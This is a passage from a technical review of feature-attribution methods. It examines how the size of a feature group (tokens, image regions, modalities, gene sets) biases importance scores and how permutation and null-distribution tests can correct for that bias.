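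Unlike ordinary permutation, conditional permutation measures only what a group adds to the information in the others. In a linear model, ordinary permutation gives a column with variance 1 and coefficient 1 a score of 2. If the column has a correlation of $r$ with the other inputs, and both are normally distributed, conditional permutation gives $2(1 - r^2)$, which is 0.38 at $r = 0.9$ and zero for an exact copy. The first two groups in the duplicate simulation would therefore score almost zero, as they did under leave-one-group-out, but the main model would not need to be retrained.

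To test the method, Chamma and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of ten groups with five features each. Five of the groups each had one useful feature. The correlation within groups was 0.8, and between groups it ranged from 0 to 0.8. With a neural network, both ordinary and conditional permutation were among the best methods at ranking useful groups above useless ones. When the groups were highly correlated, however, useless groups tested as significant more often than the intended 5% of the time under ordinary permutation, but not under conditional permutation.

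The two scores that test a group in isolation, group-only permutation and leave-one-group-in, became worse at identifying the useful groups as the correlation between groups rose. These scores measure how well a group predicts the outcome by itself, and a group with no effect can still predict it if it is correlated with groups that have one, so this result is not necessarily an error.

The main drawback of conditional permutation is that it needs a second model to predict every column of the group from all the other groups, which takes a lot of computation when groups are large. Chamma and colleagues reduced the computation by adding a linear layer at the start of the network that compresses each group into fewer numbers, or even one, and then permuting the compressed values. With 1,000 features in ten groups, this roughly halved the computing time and identified the useful groups about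 as well. Compressing every group to a single number would also give age, region and text the same length inside the network.

The researchers used this version to predict the ages of 8,357 people in the UK Biobank study from brain scans and social data. Lifestyle and education were among the most significant groups even after accounting for the brain data. When the researchers removed the non-significant groups and retrained the network, its accuracy did not visibly fall. The average error was 2.9 years.

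### Models that add up group contributions

Every score so far explains a model after training. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a model whose prediction is itself a sum of group contributions. The paper first shows why contributions from single features are not enough.

Their test starts from a baseline of zeros, inserts a set $S$ of features and compares the change in the true function $f^*$ with the total contribution assigned to that set. If $\alpha_i$ is the contribution of group $G_i$, the *insertion error* is

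$$\Big|f^*(x_S) - f^*(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S} \alpha_i\Big|$$

For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), inserting either feature alone changes nothing, but inserting both raises the output by 1. No pair of single-feature contributions can match all three results, and their errors add up to at least 1. A single group containing both features, with a contribution of 1, matches all three exactly.

You and colleagues proved a lower bound on the total error of single-feature contributions for a function with two overlapping products,

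$$\prod_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2} x_i + \prod_{i \in S_2 \cup S_3} x_i$$

where the three sets each contain a third of the $d$ features. When they computed the bound for increasing $d$, it grew exponentially.

This growth is small relative to the $2^d$ possible insertions that the total covers. Setting every contribution to zero gives a total error of $2 \times 2^{d/3}$ when all features equal 1. With 30 features, the total is 2,048 over about a billion insertions, so the average error is tiny, although the error for the complete input is 2. The bound still shows that single-feature contributions cannot represent such interactions exactly.

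The researchers also proved that a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups for zero error. In the example, the two groups have to overlap because both products use the features in $S_2$. Separate groups for age, region and text would not give zero error if a network multiplied age by something in the text.

*Sum-of-Parts* therefore learns its groups, which can overlap and differ from one input to the next. It divides an image into patches or a text into tokens, and an attention module selects the top 20% of them for each group. An existing model $h$, which stays fixed, makes a prediction from each group with everything else masked. A second attention module then gives each group a weight $c_i$, and many of these weights can be zero. The final prediction is

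$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\, h(g_i \odot x)$$

where $g_i$ is a mask that keeps only group $i$. All groups contain the same share of the input, so none can gain from being larger.

The researchers used up to 20 groups and compared the result with 14 alternatives. Most of these were standard attribution methods, adapted so that the model predicted from only the highest-scoring 20% of features.

| Task and measure | Original model | *Sum-of-Parts* | Best alternative |
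|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S images, error rate | 0.097 | 0.267 | 0.306 |
| CosmoGrid maps of matter, squared error | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.028 |
| MultiRC questions about texts, error rate | 0.318 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

*Sum-of-Parts* matched or outperformed every alternative but was clearly less accurate than the original model, especially on images. Its group contributions add up exactly to its own prediction, but they do not explain the original model's prediction from the full input. On ImageNet-S, accuracy stopped improving after five groups, and using two groups instead of five raised the error rate by six percentage points.

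The choice of groups might itself reveal the answer, which would make the weights uninformative. To check this, You and colleagues trained a separate network to identify an image's class from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for masks from one of the adapted attribution methods.

Working with cosmologists, they also used the groups to study which structures in maps of matter help predict two properties of the universe. Large regions of low density had more weight on average than dense clusters. For one of the properties, the universe's average matter density, the low-density regions averaged 50.7% and the clusters 34.0%. The model selected these groups itself, but a lender who wants one score each for age, region and text would have to fix the groups in advance, and those groups would again differ in size.

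## Words, image regions and whole modalities

The loan network's groups have the same sizes for every applicant, but in text, images and video, group sizes vary between inputs and differ widely within each one. A language model may split one word into five pieces and keep another whole, and an hour of video takes up far more of a model's input than a question about it.

### From tokens to words and passages

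Language models read text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. After reducing each token's embedding to one score, explanation software still has to combine the scores of the tokens that make up a word. Suppose a model estimates the probability of default from a written application, and three of the words have these token scores:

| Word | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Signed maximum |
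|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinancing | 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| late | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| debt-free | 0.15, −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.25 |

The maximum in this table is the highest score, so it ignores strong negative scores. The *signed maximum* takes the score with the largest absolute value and keeps its sign. Ranked by size, "refinancing" comes first under the sum, "late" under the mean and the maximum, and "debt-free" under the signed maximum. The maximum also gets the direction of "debt-free" wrong, because it keeps the effect of "debt" and drops the larger opposite effect of "free".

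The mean penalises "refinancing" for having three tokens. If the model's vocabulary contained the whole word and its single token scored 0.30, the word would rank first under all four rules.

Current libraries have different default rules for merging token attributions. The open-source library presented in *Interpreto* (2025) explains language models word by word unless the user asks for tokens or sentences, because pieces of words can be difficult to interpret. Its documentation page, *Integrated Gradients*, lists the mean as the default and the maximum, minimum, sum and signed maximum as alternatives. Jourdan and Poché's *Interpreto attribution tutorial* uses the signed maximum in one example and the maximum in another. The source code of Inseq (2023), a library for models that generate text, uses the signed maximum by default when it merges token attributions into longer spans. With these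 defaults, "late" would rank first in Interpreto and "debt-free" in Inseq.

Neither default preserves completeness, which requires a sum. Inseq's rules for other quantities do follow from their mathematical properties. It multiplies the probabilities of a span's tokens, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, and it adds their cross-entropies, which are the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Completeness is a similar reason to add integrated gradients.

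Interpreto's *API*, an overview of the library, explains that users must choose a rule only for gradient-based methods. Methods that work by changing the input, such as occlusion, mask the whole word. The two kinds of method are therefore hard to compare under the default settings. If a model adds up the contributions of its tokens, masking "refinancing" changes the output by 0.30, but the mean of its tokens' integrated gradients is 0.10. For "late", both methods give 0.20. An analyst might conclude that the methods disagree about the model when they differ only in how they treat long words.

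Sentences and passages vary in length even more than words do. Suppose a question-answering system retrieves two passages from a document collection. The first has 400 tokens. A decisive sentence accounts for 20 of them, which score 0.02 each, and the rest score zero. The second has 50 tokens that score 0.004 each. The first passage ranks higher by sum (0.40 to 0.20) and by signed maximum (0.02 to 0.004), but lower by mean (0.001 to 0.004). If the system had stored the first passage as eight pieces of 50 tokens, the piece with the decisive sentence would have a mean of 0.008 and would rank first.

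Averaging tokens into words and then words into a sentence can also give a different result from averaging all the tokens at once. The six tokens in the table have a mean of 0.067, but the three word means have a mean of 0.083, because the second calculation gives the single token of "late" as much weight as the three tokens of "refinancing". The sum and the signed maximum of a sentence are the same whether or not tokens are combined into words first.

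### Image regions of unequal area

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) ranks regions of an image by their integrated gradients per unit of area. It first divides the image into segments six times, using a standard algorithm with different settings each time. The segments overlap heavily and range from small details to large areas. It then computes integrated gradients for every pixel, using both a black and a white baseline so that neither dark nor bright pixels automatically score zero.

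The ranking starts with an empty mask $M$ and repeatedly adds the segment $s$ with the highest gain,

$$g_s = \frac{\sum_{i \in s \setminus M} \phi_i}{\mathrm{area}(s \setminus M)}$$

where $s \setminus M$ contains the segment's pixels that are not yet in the mask. The procedure ends when the mask covers the image or no segments remain. The order in which segments enter the mask is their ranking.

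A simulation by Kapishnikov and colleagues supports using the signed sum as the numerator. They generated random functions of two pixels that equalled 1 when both pixels had the value 127 and were much lower at the other points of a grid. Both pixels were essential to the output at the peak, but integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, because the method depends on the function's values all the way from the baseline. The two scores always added up to 1, so the total for the region was reliable even when the individual scores were not.

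The argument for dividing by area is weaker. Kapishnikov and colleagues reason that, of two regions, the one with the larger positive total should matter more to the classifier, which supports ranking by the sum. But their segments overlap, and the sum would often favour a large segment that contains an object and much of its surroundings. Dividing by area favours segments that fit the object closely.

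Dividing by area lowers the rank of large objects that are relevant throughout. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a beach. The sea covers 4,000 pixels that score 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.40, and a parasol covers 200 pixels that score 0.001 each, for a total of 0.20. *XRAI* ranks the parasol first, although the sea contributed twice as much to the prediction. Cutting the sea into smaller pieces does not change the ranking, since every piece has the same average score, but moving the camera can. A dog photographed from half the distance covers four times as many pixels, so if its total contribution stays the same, its score per pixel falls to a quarter.

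Kapishnikov and colleagues mention a second version of the gain, which they used for their published results. It averages the attributions over the whole mask after adding the segment, and it can be even harder on large objects. Suppose the mask has 100 pixels with a total of 0.10, and two segments remain:

| Segment | Pixels | Total | Average of the segment | Average of the mask after adding it |
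|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.00045 |
| Small | 50 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.00073 |

The first version adds the large segment next, while the second adds the small one because it lowers the mask's average score less. The small segment's average score is half the large one's, and its total is a fortieth. The researchers note that the first version can produce better results.

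They evaluated the rankings by starting with a blurred image, sharpening its regions in order of rank and measuring how quickly a classifier's accuracy recovered. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better. Grad-CAM is an older method that highlights regions using one of the network's convolutional layers.

| Method | ResNet-50 | Inception |
|---|---|---|
| *XRAI* | 0.728 | 0.727 |
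| Grad-CAM | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Integrated gradients per pixel, same baselines | 0.579 | 0.634 |

Regions clearly did better than single pixels, but the experiment does not show whether dividing by area helped, because the researchers did not rank the same segments by their totals. In the evaluation, they measured size by the compressed image file rather than the number of sharpened pixels, because a few pixels along an edge can carry more information than many in a smooth area. A calm sea has many pixels but compresses well, so it would count as large in the ranking and small in the evaluation.

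Regions of equal size avoid the problem, and they may also be good groups for other reasons. Kim, You and colleagues found in *Evaluating Groups of Features via Consistency, Contiguity, and Stability* that simple patches met their three criteria better than groups from modern segmentation tools. However, a large object covers many patches, so an analyst who wants one score for the object still has to combine the patches' scores.

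### One fog forecast in three groupings

The choice of regions can change an explanation even when importance is not divided by region size. *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models* (Krell, Kamangir and colleagues, 2023) studies FogNet, a neural network that predicts coastal fog 24 hours ahead at an airport in Port Aransas, Texas. Its input is a raster, a grid of 32 by 32 cells with 384 channels, or 393,216 numbers in total. The channels contain variables such as wind and temperature, many of them at several heights and times.

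The researchers grouped these numbers in three ways: as five sets of physically related channels, as 384 separate channels, and as small blocks of cells within each channel. They measured permutation importance for each grouping on 2,229 test cases, then added up the scores of the blocks and channels to compare all three at the level of the five sets. Two of the sets changed most:

| What the researchers shuffled | Temperature and humidity at different heights | Surface moisture, visibility and vertical air movement |
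|---|---|---|
| One block at a time | Almost no importance | Most important set |
| One channel at a time | Some importance | Most important set |
| One whole set at a time | Substantial importance | Least important set |

One explanation for the first set is that fog often forms when air temperature rises with height, a pattern that can't be seen at any single height. If the researchers shuffle the temperature at one height, the network can still detect most of the pattern from the others, but shuffling all heights together destroys it. Krell and colleagues conclude that FogNet learned large-scale patterns from this set and more local ones from surface moisture and visibility.

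Redundancy among similar channels could produce the same result, as in the earlier example of 64 identical columns shuffled one at a time. Whichever explanation is right, the block scores understate what the set contributes. An engineer who relied on these scores might remove the temperature and humidity channels, which would make the forecasts considerably worse, according to Krell and colleagues.

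The block scores were also unstable. One run took 80 hours, and the three completed runs produced maps with little similarity, although the rankings of whole channels were fairly consistent. Even for the five sets, permutation, retraining and a Shapley method based on performance gave different rankings. Retraining produced the most uniform scores, probably because a new model can learn to use other variables. Retraining a model for every number in the raster would have taken more than 786,000 hours.

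Krell and colleagues computed Shapley values for individual forecasts, treating each set of inputs as one player. Averaged over all cases, the five sets had similar effects, because about 96% of the cases had no fog. When the researchers separated the forecasts by outcome, the set covering surface moisture, visibility and vertical air movement pushed the network towards predicting fog more than the other sets did, even though it had ranked last when shuffled as a whole.

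They also computed Shapley-type values for the blocks in 293 cases. When they added these up, two of the five sets had much larger totals than the rest, so they instead counted how often each channel appeared among the 50 strongest. Counting makes weaker channels visible, but it gives a channel that barely enters the top 50 the same weight as the strongest one.

### Text against images and video

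A *modality* is a kind of input, such as text, images or sound. Researchers often want to know whether a model that accepts several modalities relies mainly on text, because it may be answering questions about a picture without using the picture. Here each modality is a group, and the groups can differ enormously in size.

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, compute a Shapley value for every text token and every patch of the image, then express each modality's absolute sum as a share of the total. The share for text is

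$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

Absolute sums tend to grow with the number of components, so the researchers keep the numbers of text tokens and image patches similar. They cut the image into more and smaller patches when the text is longer, which gave 16 patches for most of their data. They also give a score of zero to special tokens that combine information from both modalities.

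This method controls for size by changing the encoding instead of dividing the result, so the shares depend on how finely the researchers cut the image. Suppose a model adds up independent contributions from all parts of an image, and these vary around zero. Cutting every patch into four would halve the typical size of a patch's score but quadruple the number of patches, so the sum of the absolute scores would double. An even split between text and image would become one third for text and two thirds for the image.

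Matching the numbers of text tokens and image patches only roughly can also shift each modality's share of the total importance. Parcalabescu and Frank give an average of about 40 tokens and patches combined for typical captions. If 16 of these are patches, the other 24 are text tokens, and the text would receive 60% of the total even if every score had the same size.

On VALSE, a test of whether models can tell correct captions from slightly altered ones, the average text share for correct captions was 50.7% for CLIP, 41.9% for LXMERT and between 56.0% and 62.4% for four versions of ALBEF. The models were given the same images and captions, so unequal counts are unlikely to account for the differences between them. It is less certain that a share of 60% means ALBEF favours text.

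The text share can also change with the input. When LXMERT judged whether captions matched photographs, its text share was 35.5% for the right captions and 62.8% for random ones. Measures based on accuracy can miss a model's reliance on a modality. A model that correctly rejects a random caption will probably also reject it after researchers delete the image, so its accuracy stays the same and the image appears unimportant.

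Pollard and Wray, whose sums and means ranked video and question in opposite orders for VideoLLaMA3, use no matching. They count whole frames and words as features because they consider these the smallest units that mean something to a person. Their *modality contribution* is the share of the video, the question or the answer options by absolute sum, as in *MM-SHAP*. Their *per-feature contribution* is the share by mean absolute value $M$:

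$$\mathrm{PFC}_{\text{video}} = \frac{M_{\text{video}}}{M_{\text{video}} + M_{\text{question}} + M_{\text{answers}}}$$

They also tested how accuracy changed when they masked a whole modality, which gives an independent check on both measures. The table shows their results for 50 questions from EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos. In each pair, the first number is for the video and the second for the question.

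| Model | Frames | Share by total | Share per feature | Change in accuracy when masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09, 0.33 | 0.31, 0.46 | 0.00, +0.02 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20, 0.36 | 0.51, 0.36 | −0.14, +0.06 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11, 0.18 | 0.30, 0.33 | −0.18, +0.02 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.36 | −0.26, +0.04 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.07, 0.36 | −0.10, −0.06 |
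| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30, 0.14 | 0.14, 0.40 | −0.26, −0.06 |

Masking the video lowered accuracy more than masking the question for every model except FrozenBiLM, whose accuracy was no better than guessing. Neither share predicts this reliably, but the per-feature share is much further off for the three models with the most frames, where the question's share is more than twice the video's. The accuracy changes are rough, because each question counts for two percentage points.

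Pollard and Wray conclude that models make too little use of video and that single frames contribute far less than single words. The claim about frames and words follows directly from the per-feature shares. But a small share per frame is not enough to establish that models underuse video, because neighbouring frames often show almost the same scene. A model could use the video fully even if each of 180 similar frames had a very small share.

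When the researchers also added wrong answers to the questions, the answers' per-feature share fell and the shares of video and question rose. Part of this change may come from averaging the answers' share over more words. Masking gave mixed results for VideoLLaMA3. With ten extra answers, removing the video from EgoSchema questions lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points instead of 26. On LVBench, whose videos are about an hour long, the loss shrank from 20 points to 15.

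### Attention per token

Other researchers measure reliance with attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each input token when it produces an output token. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When Language Overrules*, define two measures that correct for the number of tokens. If $A_T$ is the total attention to the text tokens $\mathcal{T}$, and $A_O$ the total attention to all other tokens $\mathcal{O}$, the *modality dominance index* is

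$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{A_T / |\mathcal{T}|}{A_O / |\mathcal{O}|}$$

A value of 10 means that an average text token gets ten times as much attention as an average non-text token. Their *attention efficiency index* divides the text's share of attention by its share of tokens.

Dividing by the number of tokens can reverse a claim about which modality dominates:

| Model and input | Non-text share of attention | Text share of attention | Dominance index |
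|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 54.4% | 45.6% | 33.1 in favour of text |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B, video | 50.9% | 49.1% | 157.5 in favour of text |

These figures come from the last two layers of each model. Both models give slightly more total attention to the picture or video than to the text, but per token they appear to depend overwhelmingly on text. The two measures differ because of the token counts. The indices imply 30 to 40 image tokens for every text token in the first model and about 160 video tokens for every text token in the second. When the two modalities get equal total attention, the dominance index is the ratio of their token counts.

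The reverse happens in GraphGPT-7B, which combines text with a few tokens that describe a graph (a network of connected items). Its dominance index of 0.20 means that a graph token gets five times as much attention as a text token. But Wu and colleagues' two measures together imply that text still gets almost 90% of the total attention, because it makes up about 97% of the tokens.

To test the effect of length directly, the researchers repeated the non-text tokens five or ten times without adding information. The table shows the dominance index in the last two layers. The final column, calculated from the index, shows the factor by which ten copies changed the ratio of total text attention to total non-text attention (1 means no change).

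| Input | Original | Five copies | Ten copies | Change in the ratio of total attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 1.16 | 6.73 | 8.70 | 0.75 |
| Time series | 3.52 | 9.28 | 16.25 | 0.46 |
| Graph | 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.68 |

With ten copies, each model gave text a smaller share of its total attention than before, although Wu and colleagues interpret the rising index as growing dominance of text. Ten times as many non-text tokens would have raised the index tenfold if the shares had stayed the same, but it rose by less than that in every case.

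Neither total attention nor attention per token shows what would happen if the model lost a modality. Wu and colleagues describe their indices as diagnostic, not causal, and one of their experiments shows why the distinction matters. They sorted questions for the model LLaVA-1.5-7B into five equal groups by dominance index, then removed the images. Accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in the group where text dominated most, but rose from 15% to 20% in the group where it dominated least.

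The researchers take this as a sign that the model makes too little use of images when they matter most. But the model must have used those images, because removing them eliminated two thirds of its correct answers. The index may partly reflect question length. If images take up about the same number of tokens each time, short questions have more image tokens per text token, which raises the index. Answers to short questions may also depend more on the image.

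A score per token is more useful for deciding which tokens a model can do without. Wu and colleagues removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same when they used attention to choose which tokens to remove (33.7%, compared with 33.2% before), but fell to 30.3% when they removed tokens at random. Most image tokens were therefore redundant for these questions, though the image as a whole may still be important.

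The dominance index fell from 15.6 to 3.5 after the selective removal, which Wu and colleagues describe as reducing text dominance. Only a tenth of the image tokens were left, so the index would have fallen to about 1.6 if text and images had kept the same shares of total attention. Attention per token became more balanced, but the ratio of total text attention to total image attention therefore more than doubled.

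## Testing whether a ranking merely reflects group size

The largest groups may rank highest because they contain more information, as in Au and colleagues' simulation, or because the aggregation rule gives larger groups higher scores. Dividing by size changes the scores in both cases, so an analyst should measure the size effect before correcting for it.

With enough groups, a simple first test is to plot the logarithm of each group's score against the logarithm of its size. A slope of 1 means scores grow in proportion to size, as sums of the absolute values of noise do, and a slope of 1/2 means they grow with the square root of size. Three groups, as in the loan network, are too few for this test, because even if scores were unrelated to size, the largest group would score highest and the smallest lowest one time in six.

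Wehenkel, Sutera and colleagues (2018), in *Random Forests Based Group Importance Scores and Their Statistical Interpretation*, trained random forests on simulated data with 500 features in 50 groups of random sizes, then combined the feature scores in each group by sum, mean or maximum. When the trees split on randomly chosen features, the sums correlated strongly with group size, because larger groups supplied more of the splits whether or not those groups were useful. The mean ranked the relevant groups best in every setting. But the simulation suited the mean, because every feature in a relevant group was a noisy copy of the same signal, so no useless features lowered these groups' averages.

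A correlation with size does not show whether large groups deserve their scores. For that, the analyst needs a *reference distribution*, the scores that groups of the same size get when a chosen null hypothesis is true. If $S$ is the group's score and $S_1, \dots, S_B$ are the reference scores, then

$$z = \frac{S - \mathrm{mean}(S_b)}{\mathrm{sd}(S_b)}, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : S_b \ge S\}}{B + 1}$$

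The group's percentile is the share of reference scores below $S$. The table compares three ways to obtain the reference scores and the computation each requires for 1,000 repetitions on the loan network.

| Reference | Null hypothesis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups of other components | The group's components score like a random selection of the others | No training, and only additions if component scores already exist |
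| Added noise groups | The group has no connection with the outcome or the other inputs | 1,000 new networks with 146 inputs instead of 73 |
| Shuffled targets | No input has any connection with the outcome | 1,000 new networks with the usual 73 inputs |

### Random groups of the same size

The loan network has nine components outside the text, which is too few to form another group of 64. Suppose the lender adds 1,000 columns about applicants' bank transactions. For one applicant, the absolute scores of these columns average 0.048, with a standard deviation of 0.030 and a maximum of 0.40. Age, region and text have the same absolute sums as in the earlier example. The analyst draws random groups of 1, 8 and 64 transaction columns and adds up the absolute scores in each group.

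| Input | Size | Absolute sum | Random groups, mean | Random groups, standard deviation | z-score | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 15.1 | Above 99.9 |
| Region | 8 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 2.6 | About 99 |
| Text | 64 | 3.20 | 3.07 | 0.23 | 0.6 | About 71 |

The text has by far the largest absolute sum, but about 29% of random groups of 64 columns would have a sum at least as large. Age has the smallest sum, but that sum is the most unusual for its group size.

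The text may still be important, because a percentile measures evidence against chance, not the size of an effect. Doubling every score in the network would double every input's effect on the prediction but leave the percentiles unchanged.

Ranking groups by z-score can also bring back an advantage for large groups. If the components of a group score 10% higher on average than the transaction columns, the group's expected z-score is about $0.16\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of components and the pool of other columns is large. The expected z-score is therefore 0.16 for one component, 1.3 for 64 and 4.4 for 768, although the advantage per component is the same. The z-score helps the analyst decide whether a group's score differs from what chance would produce, but the original score is still needed to measure the size of the difference.

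Random groups can also mislead when the members of the real group are correlated, a problem biologists know from testing whether sets of genes are unusually active. *Gene Set Analysis*, a review of such tests, calls a null hypothesis *competitive* if it compares the genes in a set with all other genes. Critics of competitive tests say they can flag a set merely because its genes are correlated, which makes the set's total more variable than that of a random selection.

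The variance rises by $1 + (k-1)\bar\rho$, the same factor as for signed sums of correlated noise, except that $\bar\rho$ is now the average correlation within the set. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* derives this factor for gene sets, where it can be very large. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* reports an average correlation of 0.185 in a set of 1,538 gene transcripts, though the researchers warn that this figure may be too high. At that correlation the factor is 285, so the set carries only as much information as about five independent transcripts.

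CAMERA, a test for gene sets, includes this factor in its statistic. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives a formula equivalent to

$$\frac{\bar\phi_G - \bar\phi_{\text{rest}}}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}{k} + \dfrac{1}{n-k}}}$$

where $\bar\phi_G$ and $\bar\phi_{\text{rest}}$ are the average scores inside and outside the group, $s$ is the pooled standard deviation and $n$ is the total number of components. If the text's components averaged 0.060 and the 1,000 transaction columns averaged 0.048, the statistic would be 3.1 for independent scores but only 1.2 with a correlation of 0.1. The analyst can estimate the correlation from the scores of many applicants.

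This correction makes the test more conservative. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a test that assumed independence had found both true and false gene sets. CAMERA eliminated the false result in all seven but also missed the true result in two of them.

### Added noise groups

Noise groups can keep the correlations that random selection breaks up. Wehenkel and colleagues adapted the *mProbes* method, which copies every group and shuffles the rows of each copy as a block. Each resulting noise group has the same size and internal correlations as the original but no connection with the outcome. The analyst trains a new model on the originals and copies together, repeats this with new shuffles, and counts, for each real group, how often at least one noise group outranks it.

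When group scores are sums, this count does not correct for size. Each real group's score is compared with the highest score among all the noise groups, and the largest noise groups tend to have the highest sums, so a small useful group may have to outscore a large useless one. In simulations with 100 observations and random splits, Wehenkel and colleagues found an average of 1.75 of the five relevant groups using means and 0.35 using sums. With a more usual setting for the trees, the averages were 2.70 using means and 2.00 using sums.

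To match sizes, an analyst can compare each group only with its own shuffled copies. Testing several groups this way requires a stricter significance threshold, such as 0.05/3 for the loan network's three inputs.

Conditional permutation allows a test that doesn't require training a new network for each repetition. Chamma and colleagues compute a z-score by dividing a group's average increase in loss by the standard error of that average. If the group adds nothing to the others, the z-score approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, whatever the group's size. But for a given average increase and standard deviation, the z-score grows with the amount of data. If shuffling raises the loss by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across applicants, the z-score is 0.6 for 1,000 applicants and 6.3 for 100,000.

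### Networks trained on shuffled targets

The best-known test with shuffled targets comes from *Permutation importance* (2010), which addressed random forests' tendency to favour categorical variables with many categories. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, trains a new model, records its importance scores and repeats, as *Evaluation of variable selection methods for random forests and omics data sets* describes. Shuffling only the outcomes leaves the correlations among the inputs intact, and every group gets a reference distribution from the same set of models.

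Fitting a normal, lognormal or gamma distribution to the reference scores reduces the number of models needed. With 50 models and simple counting, $p$ cannot fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. A fitted distribution can give smaller values, but they are reliable only if the distribution has the right shape.

*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) uses shuffled targets to test P-NET, a neural network that predicts from genetic data whether a prostate cancer has spread. P-NET's hidden nodes represent genes and biological pathways, and some receive information from many more inputs than others. This resembles a difference in group size, although the importance scores are for hidden nodes instead of groups of inputs.

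The researchers trained about 50 networks on the real outcomes and about 50 on shuffled ones. The networks trained on shuffled outcomes predicted no better than chance, but they consistently gave high scores to the same nodes, and their scores correlated at 0.48 with those from the networks trained on real outcomes. P-NET already adjusts each node's score for its number of direct connections, but the bias remained because the scores still correlated with the number of nodes that could reach a node through any number of layers. *Biochemically Constrained Multi‐Omics Integration Reveals Protein–Metabolite Dependencies Across Diseases*, published in August 2026, still uses direct connections in one of its two corrections for Shapley values.

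Esser-Skala and Fortelny instead subtracted the scores obtained with shuffled outcomes. In networks for four types of cancer, the correlations between the cancers' scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before this correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. The researchers conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. However, subtraction also adds noise, which could explain part of the drop.

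They also trained networks on artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly, so any difference in scores comes from the network's structure. Running the same control on the loan network would show how the network and the aggregation rule distribute importance when all 73 columns are equally informative.

Repeated training matters even without shuffling. In DTox, another biology-inspired network, the correlations between scores from separately trained copies ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) derives how many networks an analyst has to average so that two features from different correlated groups swap places with a probability of at most $\delta$:

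$$M \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)\big)^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference between their average scores, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the observed difference across networks, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a z-score. For $\delta = 0.05$, 11 networks are enough if $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, but 271 are necessary if $\Delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$.

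Standardising scores before the comparison can hide a real effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tested differences in the activity of features inside a language model. Dividing each difference by a standard deviation made the results look larger under random labels than under real ones, because noise dominated the standard deviation there. Before this division, the largest real difference was 31.55, while the largest difference under random labels averaged 1.43, and none of the 200 shuffles reached the real value.

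Other recent tests for neural networks use different null hypotheses. *A deep learning feature importance test framework for integrating informative high-dimensional biomarkers* (January 2025) builds on a test of whether shuffling a feature changes the model's output. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their attributions and uses permutation tests to compare different models' rankings. A significant result in either test does not rule out a size effect.

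### Deletion tests and their own size problem

*Deletion tests* remove inputs in order of rank and measure how quickly the prediction falls, on the assumption that a better ranking makes it fall faster. When groups differ in size, the result depends on how the analyst counts removals.

For example, in a loan network that adds up its inputs, one applicant's age contributes 0.50, region contributes 0.60, and text contributes 1.28, with the text's share spread evenly over its 64 components. The prediction is therefore 2.38 above the baseline. The table shows how much of this difference remains after resetting some inputs to their baseline values.

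| Removal order | After one group | After two groups | After nine components |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sum: text, region, age | 1.10 | 0.50 | 2.20 |
| By mean: age, region, text | 1.88 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The test favors ranking by sum if each step removes a whole group, and ranking by mean if each step removes the same number of components. It therefore cannot settle which rule is right, because choosing the step means deciding whether size should count. Removing equal numbers of components also splits groups, and an embedding with nine of its 64 numbers replaced may not correspond to any text.

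Removing a large group, like shuffling it, also moves the input further from the data. Lin and colleagues assume that a model's output can change by at most a constant $L$ times the distance its input moves. If a group has $k$ independent components with variance 1, replacing one applicant's values with another's moves the input by about $\sqrt{2k}$. This distance is 1.4 for one component, 11 for 64 and 39 for 768. The largest possible change in the output grows in the same proportion, even if the network is no more sensitive to any single component of the larger group.

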